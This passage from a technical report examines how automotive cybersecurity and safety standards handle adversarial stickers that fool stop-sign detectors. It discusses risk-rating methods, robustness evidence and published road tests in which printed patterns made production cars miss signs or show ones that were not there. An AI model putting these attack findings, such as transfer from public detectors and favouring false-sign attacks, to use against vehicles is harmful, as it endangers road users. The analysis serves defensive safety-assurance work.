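The ISO standard does not include a worked example of a case like this one. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes it as a set of high-level steps that doesn't specify use cases. A TARA therefore covers the sticker only if someone on the team thinks of it, just as an AMLAS safety argument covers it only if someone writes the requirement.

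### Is the sign part of the item, and what does the sticker harm?

The sign is not part of the item, because ISO limits an item to electronic equipment and software in the vehicle. The standard also excludes external systems such as back-end servers from its scope, though a team "can" consider them, and a metal sign is even further outside that scope than a server.

The team has to protect the car's assets even from attacks that start outside the car, such as stickers on a stop sign, because ISO's definition of an attack does not restrict where the attacker acts. The sign belongs to what ISO calls the operational environment, and the cybersecurity concept for an item can include requirements on that environment. In principle, a carmaker could require road authorities to keep stop signs free of stickers, but the requirement would not bind them.

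Identifying the asset that the stickers harm is harder. The sign has value, but the carmaker isn't responsible for protecting it. The camera image accurately shows a sign with stickers on it. Nobody has altered the model's parameters, and its output is exactly what those parameters produce. A security engineer who understands integrity as protection against unauthorised changes to data could therefore conclude that no asset has lost its integrity.

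The better reading is that the output has lost its integrity, because it is supposed to match the world and an attacker has made sure that it does not. The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 support this. A weakness is a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and a vulnerability is a weakness that can be exploited as part of an attack path. A model's sensitivity to certain patterns is a characteristic, so it qualifies as a weakness even though nothing is broken. The table in ISO 21448 assigns attacks on "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, and under these definitions that phrase can include a classifier working as built, although it seems to leave one out.

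### Feasibility under the attack-potential method

The ISO standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, but its Annex G gives three example methods, of which the attack-potential method is the most detailed. As Breier and Hou describe it, the team scores five factors and adds the points, with a higher sum meaning a harder attack. A sum of 0 to 13 gives a high feasibility rating, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

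The next table uses the example point values from Annex G. The levels for the sticker are an illustration, and another analyst could justify different ones.

| Attacker | Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge of the item | Window of opportunity | Equipment | Sum and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who needs the carmaker's own model | Up to 6 months (17) | Expert (6) | Confidential (7) | Unlimited (0) | Standard (0) | 30, very low |
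| Expert who works on a public model for several months | Up to 6 months (17) | Expert (6) | Public (0) | Unlimited (0) | Standard (0) | 23, low |
| Expert who works on a public model for a few weeks | Up to 1 month (4) | Expert (6) | Public (0) | Unlimited (0) | Standard (0) | 10, high |
| Anyone who prints a published pattern | Up to 1 day (0) | Layman (0) | Public (0) | Unlimited (0) | Standard (0) | 0, high |

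The attacker in the first row has full knowledge of the classifier, as Eykholt and colleagues did. The two rows about public models assume that a pattern crafted for one model tends to work on others, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes. These two rows differ only in the time the expert needs, which moves the rating from low to high because the score for time jumps from 4 points to 17 after the first month.

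The person in the last row does not need to understand neural networks. Even if the team rated the window of opportunity as difficult, which adds 10 points, the attack's feasibility would still be rated high. The rating therefore depends mostly on whether the team is assessing the person who invents the attack or the person who copies it.

According to Breier and Hou, ISO/SAE 21434 does not distinguish the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it, whereas smart-card evaluators rate the two separately. Breier and Hou propose that carmakers rate a hardware attack by the effort of repeating it, unless there is evidence that each new unit needs fresh work. That is a good rule for stickers that fool a perception model, and it would make the feasibility rating high as soon as somebody publishes a working pattern.

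Retraining the detector may stop the published pattern from working. A team could claim this as a defence, but only after testing the old patterns on the new model and preferably trying new attacks.

### Feasibility under the attack-vector method

The attack-vector method rates feasibility by a single factor, how the attacker reaches the target. A network attack is rated high, an adjacent one (from nearby, for example over a short-range wireless link) medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. Breier and Hou point out that any path that needs physical access therefore gets the lowest rating, whatever the asset, the attacker or the implementation.

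This makes some sense for a control unit behind the dashboard, because the attacker has to get into the car, usually one car at a time. It makes very little sense for a sign, because the attacker needs physical access to the sign but not to the car, and one altered sign can affect every passing car with that detector. The attack-vector method still rates the attack as very low if the team classes it as physical, which is the obvious choice because someone has to put stickers on the sign.

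A team could instead argue for the adjacent class, because the attacker acts at a distance from the vehicle and reaches it through a sensor, much as in an attack over a short-range link. But the four classes come from computer security, and none was designed for an attack through the scene in front of a camera. The example values include no guidance on which class to choose, and the choice between physical and adjacent changes the rating by two levels.

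Annex G's remaining method takes its formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws. Exploitability is E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U, where V is the attack vector, C is complexity, P is the privileges the attacker needs and U is user interaction. A physical vector sets V to 0.20. The product of C, P and U is at most 0.556, for the easiest attack, so a physical attack scores at most 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556, or about 0.91. Scores up to 1.05 count as very low. With an adjacent vector, the same easy attack would score 2.84.

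### From the rating to a decision

The example risk matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 gives a severe impact a risk value of 2 if attack feasibility is very low and 5 if it is high. An assessment that conforms to the standard can therefore place the same sticker on the same sign near the bottom of the scale or at the top, depending on how feasibility is rated.

If the team rates the impact as major instead of severe, perhaps because the vehicle is a slow shuttle, a very low feasibility gives a risk value of 1, the lowest on the scale. For threat scenarios with that value, ISO permits the team to skip subclause 9.5 of the concept phase, all of clause 10 on product development and all of clause 11 on validation. An attack that could injure a pedestrian would then need no cybersecurity requirement, test or validation of its own. A note says that risks with a value of 1 can still have consequences, and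 that the team then treats them, though possibly with less rigour.

These clauses apply at a risk value of 2, but the team may retain the risk. If that decision rests on assumptions, the team records the reason as a cybersecurity claim, which can be monitored. Many reviewers would accept a claim as short as "Attackers would need physical access."

A more serious argument for retaining the risk is that an attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can get the same result without expertise by stealing the sign, turning it round or putting a bag over it. Breier and Hou formalise this reasoning for hardware attacks. They treat a sophisticated path as irrelevant if an easy one causes all the same damage and is no harder on any factor. Where the carmaker can't remove the easy path, the sophisticated one adds nothing to the risk.

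The argument holds only if the consequences are the same, and for signs they differ somewhat. Drivers notice a missing stop sign and report it, but they can still read one with a few stickers on it, so it can stay up for months. A misread sign can also be worse than a missing one, because a car that reads it as a 100 km/h speed limit may accelerate. Many crafted inputs also have no crude equivalent. For example, a pattern on a parked lorry's rear door might hide the lorry from a car's detector, which would be hard to do by cruder means.

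If the team does not retain the risk, it could avoid it by not relying on the camera for stop signs, or reduce it with a map of known signs or with adversarial training. Only tests on the model can show how far adversarial training reduces the risk. Breier and Hou point out that a feasibility rating for a hardware attack is a claim about the implementation's resistance, "whether or not anyone has checked it". They propose giving no credit for resistance until there is evidence, and requiring test results, not just a supplier's summary, where the impact is major or severe and the compromised asset is the same in every unit. A perception model is the same in every car of a series. If carmakers applied these rules to perception, the TARA would require adversarial testing, but the rules are Breier and Hou's proposal for hardware and are not part of ISO/SAE 21434.

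### What ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 name

The public part of ISO/SAE 21434 does not mention AI, machine learning or perception, which is unsurprising because the standard does not prescribe specific technology. Its definitions cover crafted inputs to a perception model, but a team working from the standard alone would find no reminder that an image can be used as an attack.

UN Regulation 155 matters more because it is binding. To get type approval, the official permission to put a vehicle model on the market, a manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle. Wooderson and colleagues note that the regulation applies in the EU, Japan and South Korea, among other places. Annex 5 lists threats that the risk assessment has to consider. Breier and Hou cite its entries on the extraction of cryptographic keys, debug ports left over from development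 and the manipulation of electronic hardware.

No entry in the list as adopted in 2020 names machine-learned models or objects placed at the roadside. The closest entry covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, which fits a jammed radar better than a tampered sign. But the regulation also requires the manufacturer to consider "any other relevant risk", so an approval authority could ask about stickers, though it could not point to an entry that the manufacturer had skipped.

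The EU AI Act does name crafted inputs, but it hardly applies to cars directly. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples. Under Article 2(2), however, most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply to products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's type-approval regulations. The Act instead amends those regulations so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further rules on AI safety components under them. Article 15 can thus affect carmakers only through later vehicle legislation. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) counts automated driving among the high-risk applications for which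 the Act mandates robustness, which is too simple for type-approved vehicles. In August 2025, Wooderson and colleagues thought that AI requirements might be added to type approval or that the industry might be left to follow the general frameworks. They described the content and timing of any UN rules on AI in vehicles as unclear.

### What published TARAs on perception found missing

In the most relevant published analysis, Pavlitska and colleagues combined a TARA with the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and applied both to the camera perception of a car at level 3 or above. They examined five known limitations of neural networks, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness, and identified three threat scenarios arising from lack of robustness.

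| Threat scenario | Asset | Feasibility, with the reason given | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted object placed in the scene | Sensor data | Medium: physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
| Sticker on a vehicle makes the model see an empty road | Perception outputs | Medium: needs physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |
| Manipulated images in the training data | Behaviour of the network | High: easy injection | High | Monitoring of dataset integrity |

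"Physical access" leads to a medium rating here, but would lead to a very low one under the attack-vector method. The study shows that a TARA can treat crafted objects as a high risk when analysts have them in mind from the start, but it gives little evidence of what an ordinary team would do. Pavlitska and colleagues admit that their ratings are subjective and that they used no incident data or expert panel. Some ratings are open to dispute. For example, slipping images into a carmaker's training set is not obviously easier than putting a sticker on a car. They also rate everything as high, medium or low, so their results can't be converted into the standard's risk values from 1 to 5.

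They conclude that neither safety analysis nor security analysis alone fully covers the failures these limitations cause. That seems right, and their tables suggest a further gap. The hazard analysis produces a safety goal to ensure robustness against adversarial manipulation, and the TARA produces a decision to use adversarial training. Neither specifies how strong an attack the model must withstand or how often it may fail.

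Earlier studies had covered parts of the problem. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Ghosh and others applied a TARA to perception in 2023, including attacks on traffic signs, and Grosse and Alahi rated the exposure and severity of published attacks in 2024 but did not complete a TARA. Schröder and Breier tried to measure the effort needed to attack machine-learning models in automated driving and, according to Breier and Hou, concluded that no single value can express it. If they are right, the attack-potential sum is the wrong kind of measure for these attacks, even if a team chooses the levels carefully.

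Practitioners have noticed the gap too. Wallace Ruiz, in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a slide deck from the testing company DEKRA, uses a modified speed-limit sign as his example of an attack at the point of use. He lists the TARA among the practices companies need to adapt for AI, and says certification lacks a catalogue of attack methods for AI. His view carries some weight because he belongs to ISO's working group on automotive cybersecurity, though DEKRA sells the kind of assessment he recommends.

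### ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and other new documents

*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes two follow-up projects that the joint ISO and SAE working group began after publishing ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 covers cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility, ISO/SAE TR 8477 covers verification and validation, and neither is about AI.

ISO/SAE PAS 8475 does not seem to have been published yet. In December 2025, Wooderson expected publication in early 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), with an edition date of July 2026. In October 2026, Breier and Hou described the document as "under publication". What follows is therefore based on slides about drafts.

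A cybersecurity assurance level sets how rigorously a company carries out its cybersecurity work on a given goal. Wooderson (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* that the team determines the level from the impact and the attack vector. This raises the same difficulty as feasibility. In the example in Annex E of the 2021 standard, a severe impact with a physical vector leads to level 2 of 4, the lowest for that impact. Lightman (2025) reports in *Overview of PAS 8475* that the draft has only three levels (basic, intermediate and advanced), and that the level should rest on stable factors because risk can change over time. This is sensible for planning, but it means that the level stays the same when somebody publishes a printable sticker pattern, which is when the company most needs to examine the attack more closely.

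Targeted attack feasibility is more promising. It is the feasibility rating that an item or component should have after the company has applied its controls. In Lightman's example, a customer who buys a component for use behind a secure gateway tells the supplier to reduce the feasibility of an attack path to medium, without having to disclose the architecture around the component. A carmaker could similarly tell the supplier of a sign detector that the feasibility of attacks with printed patterns must be rated low or lower. This would come closer to a robustness requirement than anything in the current standard.

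The concept has two weaknesses. It was due to appear only in an informative annex, so nobody would have to use it. The target's usefulness also depends on the rating method. If the company uses the attack-vector method, a sticker attack is already rated as having very low feasibility, so the supplier meets the target without changing the model.

The drafts are no more specific about testing. Wooderson lists examples of verification activities from the draft, such as penetration testing, fuzz testing (feeding software large numbers of malformed or random inputs) and static analysis. The techniques for deriving test cases are the same four that Hawkins lists for ISO/PAS 8800, from analysis of requirements to error guessing, so handing the problem to cybersecurity does not bring better ones. Sticker attacks fit best under penetration testing, which ISO defines as mimicking real-world attacks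 to find ways to compromise the cybersecurity goals. A tester who knew the research could try a printed sign on the test track. ISO/SAE TR 8477 will give more guidance on verification and validation, but as a technical report it cannot set requirements, and Wooderson says it focuses on objectives rather than solutions.

Any ISO work on AI in cars is taking place outside the cybersecurity group. DIN lists the technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 under the working group on safety and AI, which is part of the same subcommittee. Wooderson and colleagues also mention standards from outside the car industry, namely ISO/IEC 27090 and a European standard in preparation on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems.

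### The case for the handover

One advantage of making the cybersecurity team responsible for attacks is that it avoids the risk of two teams each assuming the other is handling them. Another is that the cybersecurity process already exists and is backed by law, whereas ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 and AMLAS are voluntary. A type-approval authority can ask about a threat in the manufacturer's risk assessment.

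Cybersecurity engineers are also used to thinking about determined opponents. Wooderson and colleagues write that the manufacturer has limited time before production, while attackers have the whole life of the vehicle and need to succeed only once. ISO/SAE 21434 addresses this with monitoring and vulnerability management until the end of cybersecurity support. The TARA also does not require the team to estimate how often attacks happen.

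The safety team can be involved too. The published ISO text says organisations "shall" identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and set up communication channels with them. A note names functional safety as one of those disciplines, and an example suggests exchanging threat scenarios, hazards, cybersecurity goals and safety goals. A competent company could use this channel for the whole handover.

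### The case against it

A TARA produces a risk value, a treatment decision and perhaps a cybersecurity goal or claim, but the safety case needs a figure for how well the model performs. In the stop-sign example that Hawkins and the AMLAS researchers use, the detector has to find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The cybersecurity team might rate the sticker's risk at 5, decide on adversarial training, and then record and retain a remaining risk of 2. The safety engineer still wouldn't know whether the detector finds a stickered sign in 90% of frames or in none.

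The public text does not require the cybersecurity team to find out how well the perception model performs under attack. It requires the two teams to communicate, but its examples of what they exchange do not include a measure of that performance. The cybersecurity team could meet the requirement by sending its list of threat scenarios.

The argument from expertise is also weaker than it looks, because an engineer who knows how attackers behave on a network doesn't necessarily know how to compute a pattern that fools a detector, or how to train a model against it. In 2021, Dede and colleagues described the lack of security knowledge about AI among developers and system designers as a major barrier, and recommended teams that combine experts in cars, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also wanted companies to assess the security and robustness of AI components throughout the life cycle,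 not only during development. A TARA update would trigger such an assessment only if the TARA already covered the model's robustness.

A usable metric is not hard to write down. Wallace Ruiz proposes a requirement for product certification under which an adversarial pattern within a stated perturbation boundary shall not cause a prediction error above a stated error boundary. The test gets stronger at higher certification levels. Level 2 uses random perturbations or public tools, level 3 uses state-of-the-art attacks for the particular domain, and levels above that use formal or semi-formal arguments. Random perturbations are a poor test for stickers, since an attacker does not choose at random. But the template includes the two boundaries, which a TARA lacks. The cybersecurity team could set the perturbation boundary because it knows what an attacker can do to a sign, but only the safety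 team can set the error boundary, which depends on how many frames the car can miss and still stop.

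## Can evidence of robustness to distribution shift stand in for robustness to attack?

Evidence about distribution shift can replace evidence about attacks only when it shows a limit on how badly the model can perform in the worst case. Tests in rain, fog and dirt usually estimate how often a model fails on average, whereas an attacker looks for a change that makes it fail. Such tests are much more useful for revealing weakness to attack than for showing robustness to it, because a model that often fails on random changes will also fail on chosen ones.

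### Two different quantities

Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, or error, of a model with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. A test of distribution shift estimates

A(θ, Q) = E[L(θ, x, y)], where (x, y) comes from Q.

E stands for the average, and Q is the shifted distribution, such as photographs of stop signs in fog. A test of adversarial robustness estimates

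W(θ, S) = E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)], where (x, y) comes from the ordinary distribution P and the maximum is over every change δ in the set S.

As in the formula for adversarial training, S is the set of changes that the attacker could make.

The main difference is that Q doesn't depend on the model, while the attacker's δ depends on θ. Fog, for example, is the same for every detector, before and after retraining. A fixed set of test images therefore measures A, even if it includes attack images computed against an earlier model.

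Suppose Q is the distribution produced by applying a change from S, chosen at random or by any other rule, to each ordinary image. Then A(θ, Q) ≤ W(θ, S), because no change in S can do more damage than the worst one. If random stickers on a sign cause a 10% error rate, the worst stickers from the same set cause at least 10%, but a 0.1% error rate under random stickers does not rule out 100% under the worst ones.

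W is slightly too pessimistic for a printed sticker. It lets the attacker choose a new δ for every image, but a sticker stays the same while the car approaches, so one pattern has to work at many distances and angles. The attacker maximises the average loss over those frames. This is harder for the attacker, but the result is still a maximum over patterns, and that maximum depends on θ.

### Counting frames on the way to a stop sign

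In the AMLAS example, requirement SR1 is that the detector finds a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues give no speed or frame rate, but a car travelling at 50 km/h and recording 30 frames a second would cover 80 metres in 5.76 seconds and record about 173 frames. The detector would have to find the sign in at least 165 of them, so SR1 would allow up to 8 misses.

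Eight scattered misses do little harm. They split the other 165 frames into at most nine runs, so at least one run has 19 or more detections and lasts over half a second. Decision software that waits for several detections will get them. A sticker is different because it is present in every frame.

| Case | Misses in 173 frames | Frames with a detection | Meets 95% for this sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
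| Random misses, 2% of frames | about 3 | 98% | Yes |
| The most that SR1 allows | 8 | 95.4% | Yes |
| Sticker that works in 84.8% of frames, as in the drive-by test by Eykholt and colleagues | about 147 | 15% | No |
| Sticker that works in every frame | 173 | 0% | No |

The third row is only an illustration, because it uses a rate from a different model. Still, it shows that even a sticker that is far from perfect can cause 18 times the permitted misses. A higher frame rate wouldn't help much, because the extra frames would show the same sticker.

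The team can catch the sticker with SR1 only if it counts frames for each sign separately, because an average over a whole route can hide a few signs that the detector misses in every frame.

The same thing happens in the "minor damage" category of the AMLAS feature table. Imagine 1,000 test images of signs with dents and scratches, of which the model detects 970. Ten more images show one sign with an attacker's sticker, and the model misses all ten. The share of detections falls from 97% to 96%, which nobody would investigate. (AMLAS scores the detector by mean average precision, which is more complicated, but it is also an average.)

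Natural causes of missed signs can persist too. A branch can hide a sign in every frame, and a faded sign looks faded from every angle, so a careful team should count misses per sign even if it doesn't care about attackers. But a team can drive around and estimate how many signs are behind branches, and that number doesn't go up because somebody has studied the detector.

### What noise tests reveal about attacks

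There is a serious case that robustness to distribution shift and robustness to attack are closely linked. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that errors on randomly corrupted images and on crafted ones have the same origin. If a model makes any errors when random noise is added to an image, some misclassified images must lie near the clean one, and an attacker can find them.

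For a linear model the relationship is exact. If μ is the error rate under Gaussian noise of strength σ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy version of a small colour image with 3,072 values lies about 5.54 away from the original, because random noise changes every value a little. So an attacker needs a change more than 20 times smaller than the random change that fools the model once in 100 attempts.

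Ford and colleagues then measured neural networks on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found the nearest errors at roughly the distances the linear formula predicts. Adversarial training improved performance in noise, and training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attack. They also tested several published defences that had already failed against better attacks. None of these improved performance in random noise either, so a simple noise test would have shown that they were weak.

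This supports running shift tests, but not relying on good results. Under the same formula, cutting the error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million raises d only from 0.23 to about 0.48. The attacker then needs a change about twice as large, which may still be too small for a person to notice.

The link is also weakest where a carmaker would want to use it, because weather is harder to relate to attacks than noise is. Adversarial training made models worse in fog and at low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified 55% of images correctly, against 85% for the ordinary model. One model for handwritten digits became more robust to small crafted changes without becoming more robust to noise. The distances in the formula describe small changes spread over the whole image, so they do not describe a sticker.

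### Do the two kinds of robustness improve together?

Recent comparisons of many models suggest that robustness to distribution shift often doesn't come with robustness to attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compares 326 image classifiers on ImageNet. It reports their accuracy under two standard attacks, on images with common corruptions such as JPEG compression, and on images from other domains such as sketches. Across all the models, robustness to attack had no statistically significant rank correlation with robustness to corruptions or to changes of domain, though some earlier, smaller studies had found one.

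Their comparisons of training methods show why a single rule would fail. Each figure below is the average share of ordinary accuracy that the models in a group keep, before or after the change in training.

| Change from standard supervised training | Under attack | Corrupted images | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| A 600-epoch training recipe called A1 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
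| Self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Vision-language models | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

The last row should worry a safety team most. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, lost no accuracy on the other domains but were easier to attack than the models they replaced. A team that chose its detector on shift results alone could pick a more vulnerable model without knowing it. In the first row, the two small changes on the right are not statistically significant. The fall to 0.06 in the second row is steep enough to need independent confirmation.

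Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar result with a stronger attack. They ran AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks, on 118 models and compared the results with 106 other benchmarks. One group of benchmarks covers engineering tasks, including reduced contrast and out-of-distribution images. The average score on that group explained at most 27% of the variation in accuracy under attack, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant at the largest attack strength, a change of 1/255 per pixel. Researchers normally test much larger changes, so the study provides little evidence about attackers who can make them.

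Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness to attack better than the average, and those that measure whether a model recognises objects by shape rather than texture were among the best. A safety team could use such a benchmark to choose between candidate models, but not as evidence that the chosen one is robust to attack.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100,000 models and found that a model that improves under one distribution shift usually improves under others. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) had already reported that accuracy under many natural shifts rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under small crafted changes does not. Models with ordinary training have almost no resistance to such changes, however accurate they are. A model that does better in rain, fog and glare therefore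 can't be assumed to do better against attacks, though an engineer could easily expect it to.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer part of a theoretical explanation for the mixed results. They consider data with a core feature, which always matches the label, and a spurious one, which matches it only most of the time. For a stop sign, the core feature might be the octagon and the spurious one a white line on the road. They train one classifier, compute attacks on it, train a second classifier on the attacked data and test it on data where the spurious feature no longer helps predict the label. If the spurious link in the training data is moderate, attacks that change every feature by a limited amount make the second classifier less dependent on the spurious feature. If the link is very strong, this happens only when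 the core feature is easy to learn, and otherwise the attacks can increase the dependence. The experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show which case applies to a real set of road images. They do show that the effect can depend on the dataset, so a result from another benchmark is hard to apply.

A study of robustness to attack may mostly measure robustness to distribution shift. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report that ten times more training data lowers the attack success rate by about 3 percentage points. Their attacks include random perturbations, common image corruptions and artistic renditions, applied without any search against the particular model. Most of these are distribution shift in the terms used here, so a safety case would be wrong to cite the title as evidence about attackers. The study also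 has the useful finding that models fine-tuned on images with geometric masks coped with masks of a different structure, but not with masks in different colours.

### When researchers attacked production cars

All of these studies tested classifiers on datasets, but a car does more with an image than classify it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the perception system of a commercial car. A broader test produced very different results.

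Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent-model cars from top-selling US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security symposium. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including one by Eykholt and colleagues. Since they had no access to the cars' own models, they computed each pattern on two public detectors and relied on it working on the cars too. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car. They tested each combination in three drives.

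The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks carried over to an unfamiliar model. The two successful combinations both involved the stop sign on the same car, and in each the attack worked on all three drives.

Wang and colleagues think one major reason is what they call spatial memorisation. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of them still behaved as though the sign were there. A car like this needs to recognise a sign only once as it approaches, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could store it, while one who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once.

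A car's approach to a sign can be divided into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign in memory. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability f, its chance of hiding a real sign is f^m, because it must succeed in every stretch. Its chance of planting a false sign is 1 − (1 − f)^m, because one success is enough. With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding works about 3% of the time and planting about 97%. The usual research metric averages over frames and would give 50% for both.

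Re-scoring the published hiding attacks this way, with an attacker who knows the detector completely, cut the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' attack from 56.8% to 6.6%. Another attack's success rate fell only from 87.1% to 45.1%, so memory doesn't make a detector safe against every pattern.

Memory also can't explain all the results on the road. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks worked on had it. Some of the attacks probably failed because their patterns didn't carry over from the public detectors to the car's own model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly understand the causes, because the systems are closed.

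The low test speed probably also made the attack less likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the limit in the car park they used, from about 50 metres away. Suppose a car needs a full second to store a sign, and a sticker hides the sign in 90% of one-second stretches. At 5 mph the approach takes about 22 seconds and the sticker succeeds 9% of the time. At 50 km/h it takes 3.6 seconds and the sticker succeeds 68% of the time. This rough calculation uses assumed values, but it suggests the 6.67% might have been higher at normal speed.

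Newer work fits the prediction about false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack called DiffSign and tests it on two production cars. In 97% of drives, with ten drives per scenario, the cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning that was not there. Both studies measured success by what the car displayed to the driver, so neither shows whether a car that acts on signs by itself would have braked or sped up.

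### What this means for the component and for the vehicle

These results show that claims about the component and the vehicle need different evidence. A detector can fail in more than half of the frames under attack while the vehicle still shows the right sign. A team that argues only at component level would overstate the danger of hiding attacks and understate the danger of false signs, which the vehicle's memory retains.

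AMLAS requirement SR2, which limits false stop-sign detections to less than 1% in each frame, illustrates the second problem. If a car stored a sign after a single frame, and errors were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false stop sign on 82% of 173-frame stretches of road. Real systems presumably wait for more frames, but how long they wait is a property of the vehicle that the detector's figures don't include.

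The vehicle-level team can take credit for memory, maps or a second sensor, as long as it states which attacks they help against. It should be more careful with failed attacks. The failure of 28 combinations on four cars shows that these particular patterns didn't work under these conditions, but not that the detectors are robust, because the attackers didn't have the cars' models. Someone who extracted a model from a scrapped car would have one to work with.

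The 6.67% is also an average over attacks, and has the same weakness as an average over weather. An attacker can choose whichever of the six patterns available for a sign works best. On the vulnerable car, an attacker who tried all six on a stop sign would have found two that worked every time. For owners of that car the relevant figure is 100%, and quoting the overall rate in a safety case would hide this.

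Evidence also doesn't transfer well between vehicles. If a supplier sells the same detector to two carmakers and only one builds memory into its system, the same sticker can be harmless in one car and dangerous in the other, even though the supplier's component-level argument would be identical for both.

### When one argument can serve both purposes

One argument can cover distribution shift and attacks if it bounds the worst case over a stated set. Suppose a team shows that W(θ, S) ≤ b, so that even the worst change in S causes an average loss of at most b. Then A(θ, Q) ≤ b for every Q that consists of changes from S, because A(θ, Q) ≤ W(θ, S). The bound holds whether a vandal, a careless painter or an attacker with a computer made the change.

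For the stop sign, S could contain every pattern that covers up to 10% of the sign's face. These patterns include band stickers, bird droppings and small patches of graffiti, as well as anything an attacker could print at that size. If the detector finds the sign in at least 165 of the 173 frames for every pattern in S, SR1 holds for each of these signs. The team wouldn't need to estimate how many people attack signs, which it has no sound way to do.

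The team has to state the argument's limits. The bound covers only changes in S, so a bound for stickers doesn't cover snow or heavy rain, and a bound over fog levels, as in the DeepCert example, doesn't cover stickers. The results of Ford and colleagues suggest that training for a sticker bound could make the model perform worse in fog. The bound also applies only to the images the team checked, so those images still have to represent the roads where the car will drive.

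A proof gives an upper limit on W, while a search for attacks gives only a lower limit, since a better search might find something worse. Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven models because AutoAttack couldn't run on them properly, and they suspect that earlier reports of robustness in this family of models were too optimistic for the same reason. A team that has only searched can still present the result, but it should describe how hard it searched and not call the figure an upper limit.

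At vehicle level the bound can be less demanding. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared (another assumed value), it needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it has to decide within the first 48 metres, or about 104 frames. A car that reliably stores a sign after one second of detections would need only 30 good frames in a row among those 104, for every pattern in S. That is much easier than getting 165 out of 173. False signs would need a separate bound, because a single second of wrong detections is enough for the attack to succeed.

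## How have published safety cases built on these frameworks dealt with crafted inputs?

The most detailed public safety case for a perception model in a car leaves out crafted inputs, on the grounds that they are outside the scope of ISO 21448. That is true of ISO 21448, but it does not settle what AMLAS requires. Other public applications of AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 to road vehicles mostly concern components that do not recognise signs or pedestrians, so they provide little evidence about attacks on perception.

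### The SMIRK emergency brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the machine-learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues believe this is the first full application of AMLAS by people who did not write the framework.

When SMIRK's radar reports an object ahead, the software calculates how soon the car will hit it. If the answer is under 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a widely used object detector that the team trained to find pedestrians. A "safety cage" checks any detection. Its main part is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is good at rebuilding images like those in its training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. If the cage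 accepts the detection, the car brakes with full force.

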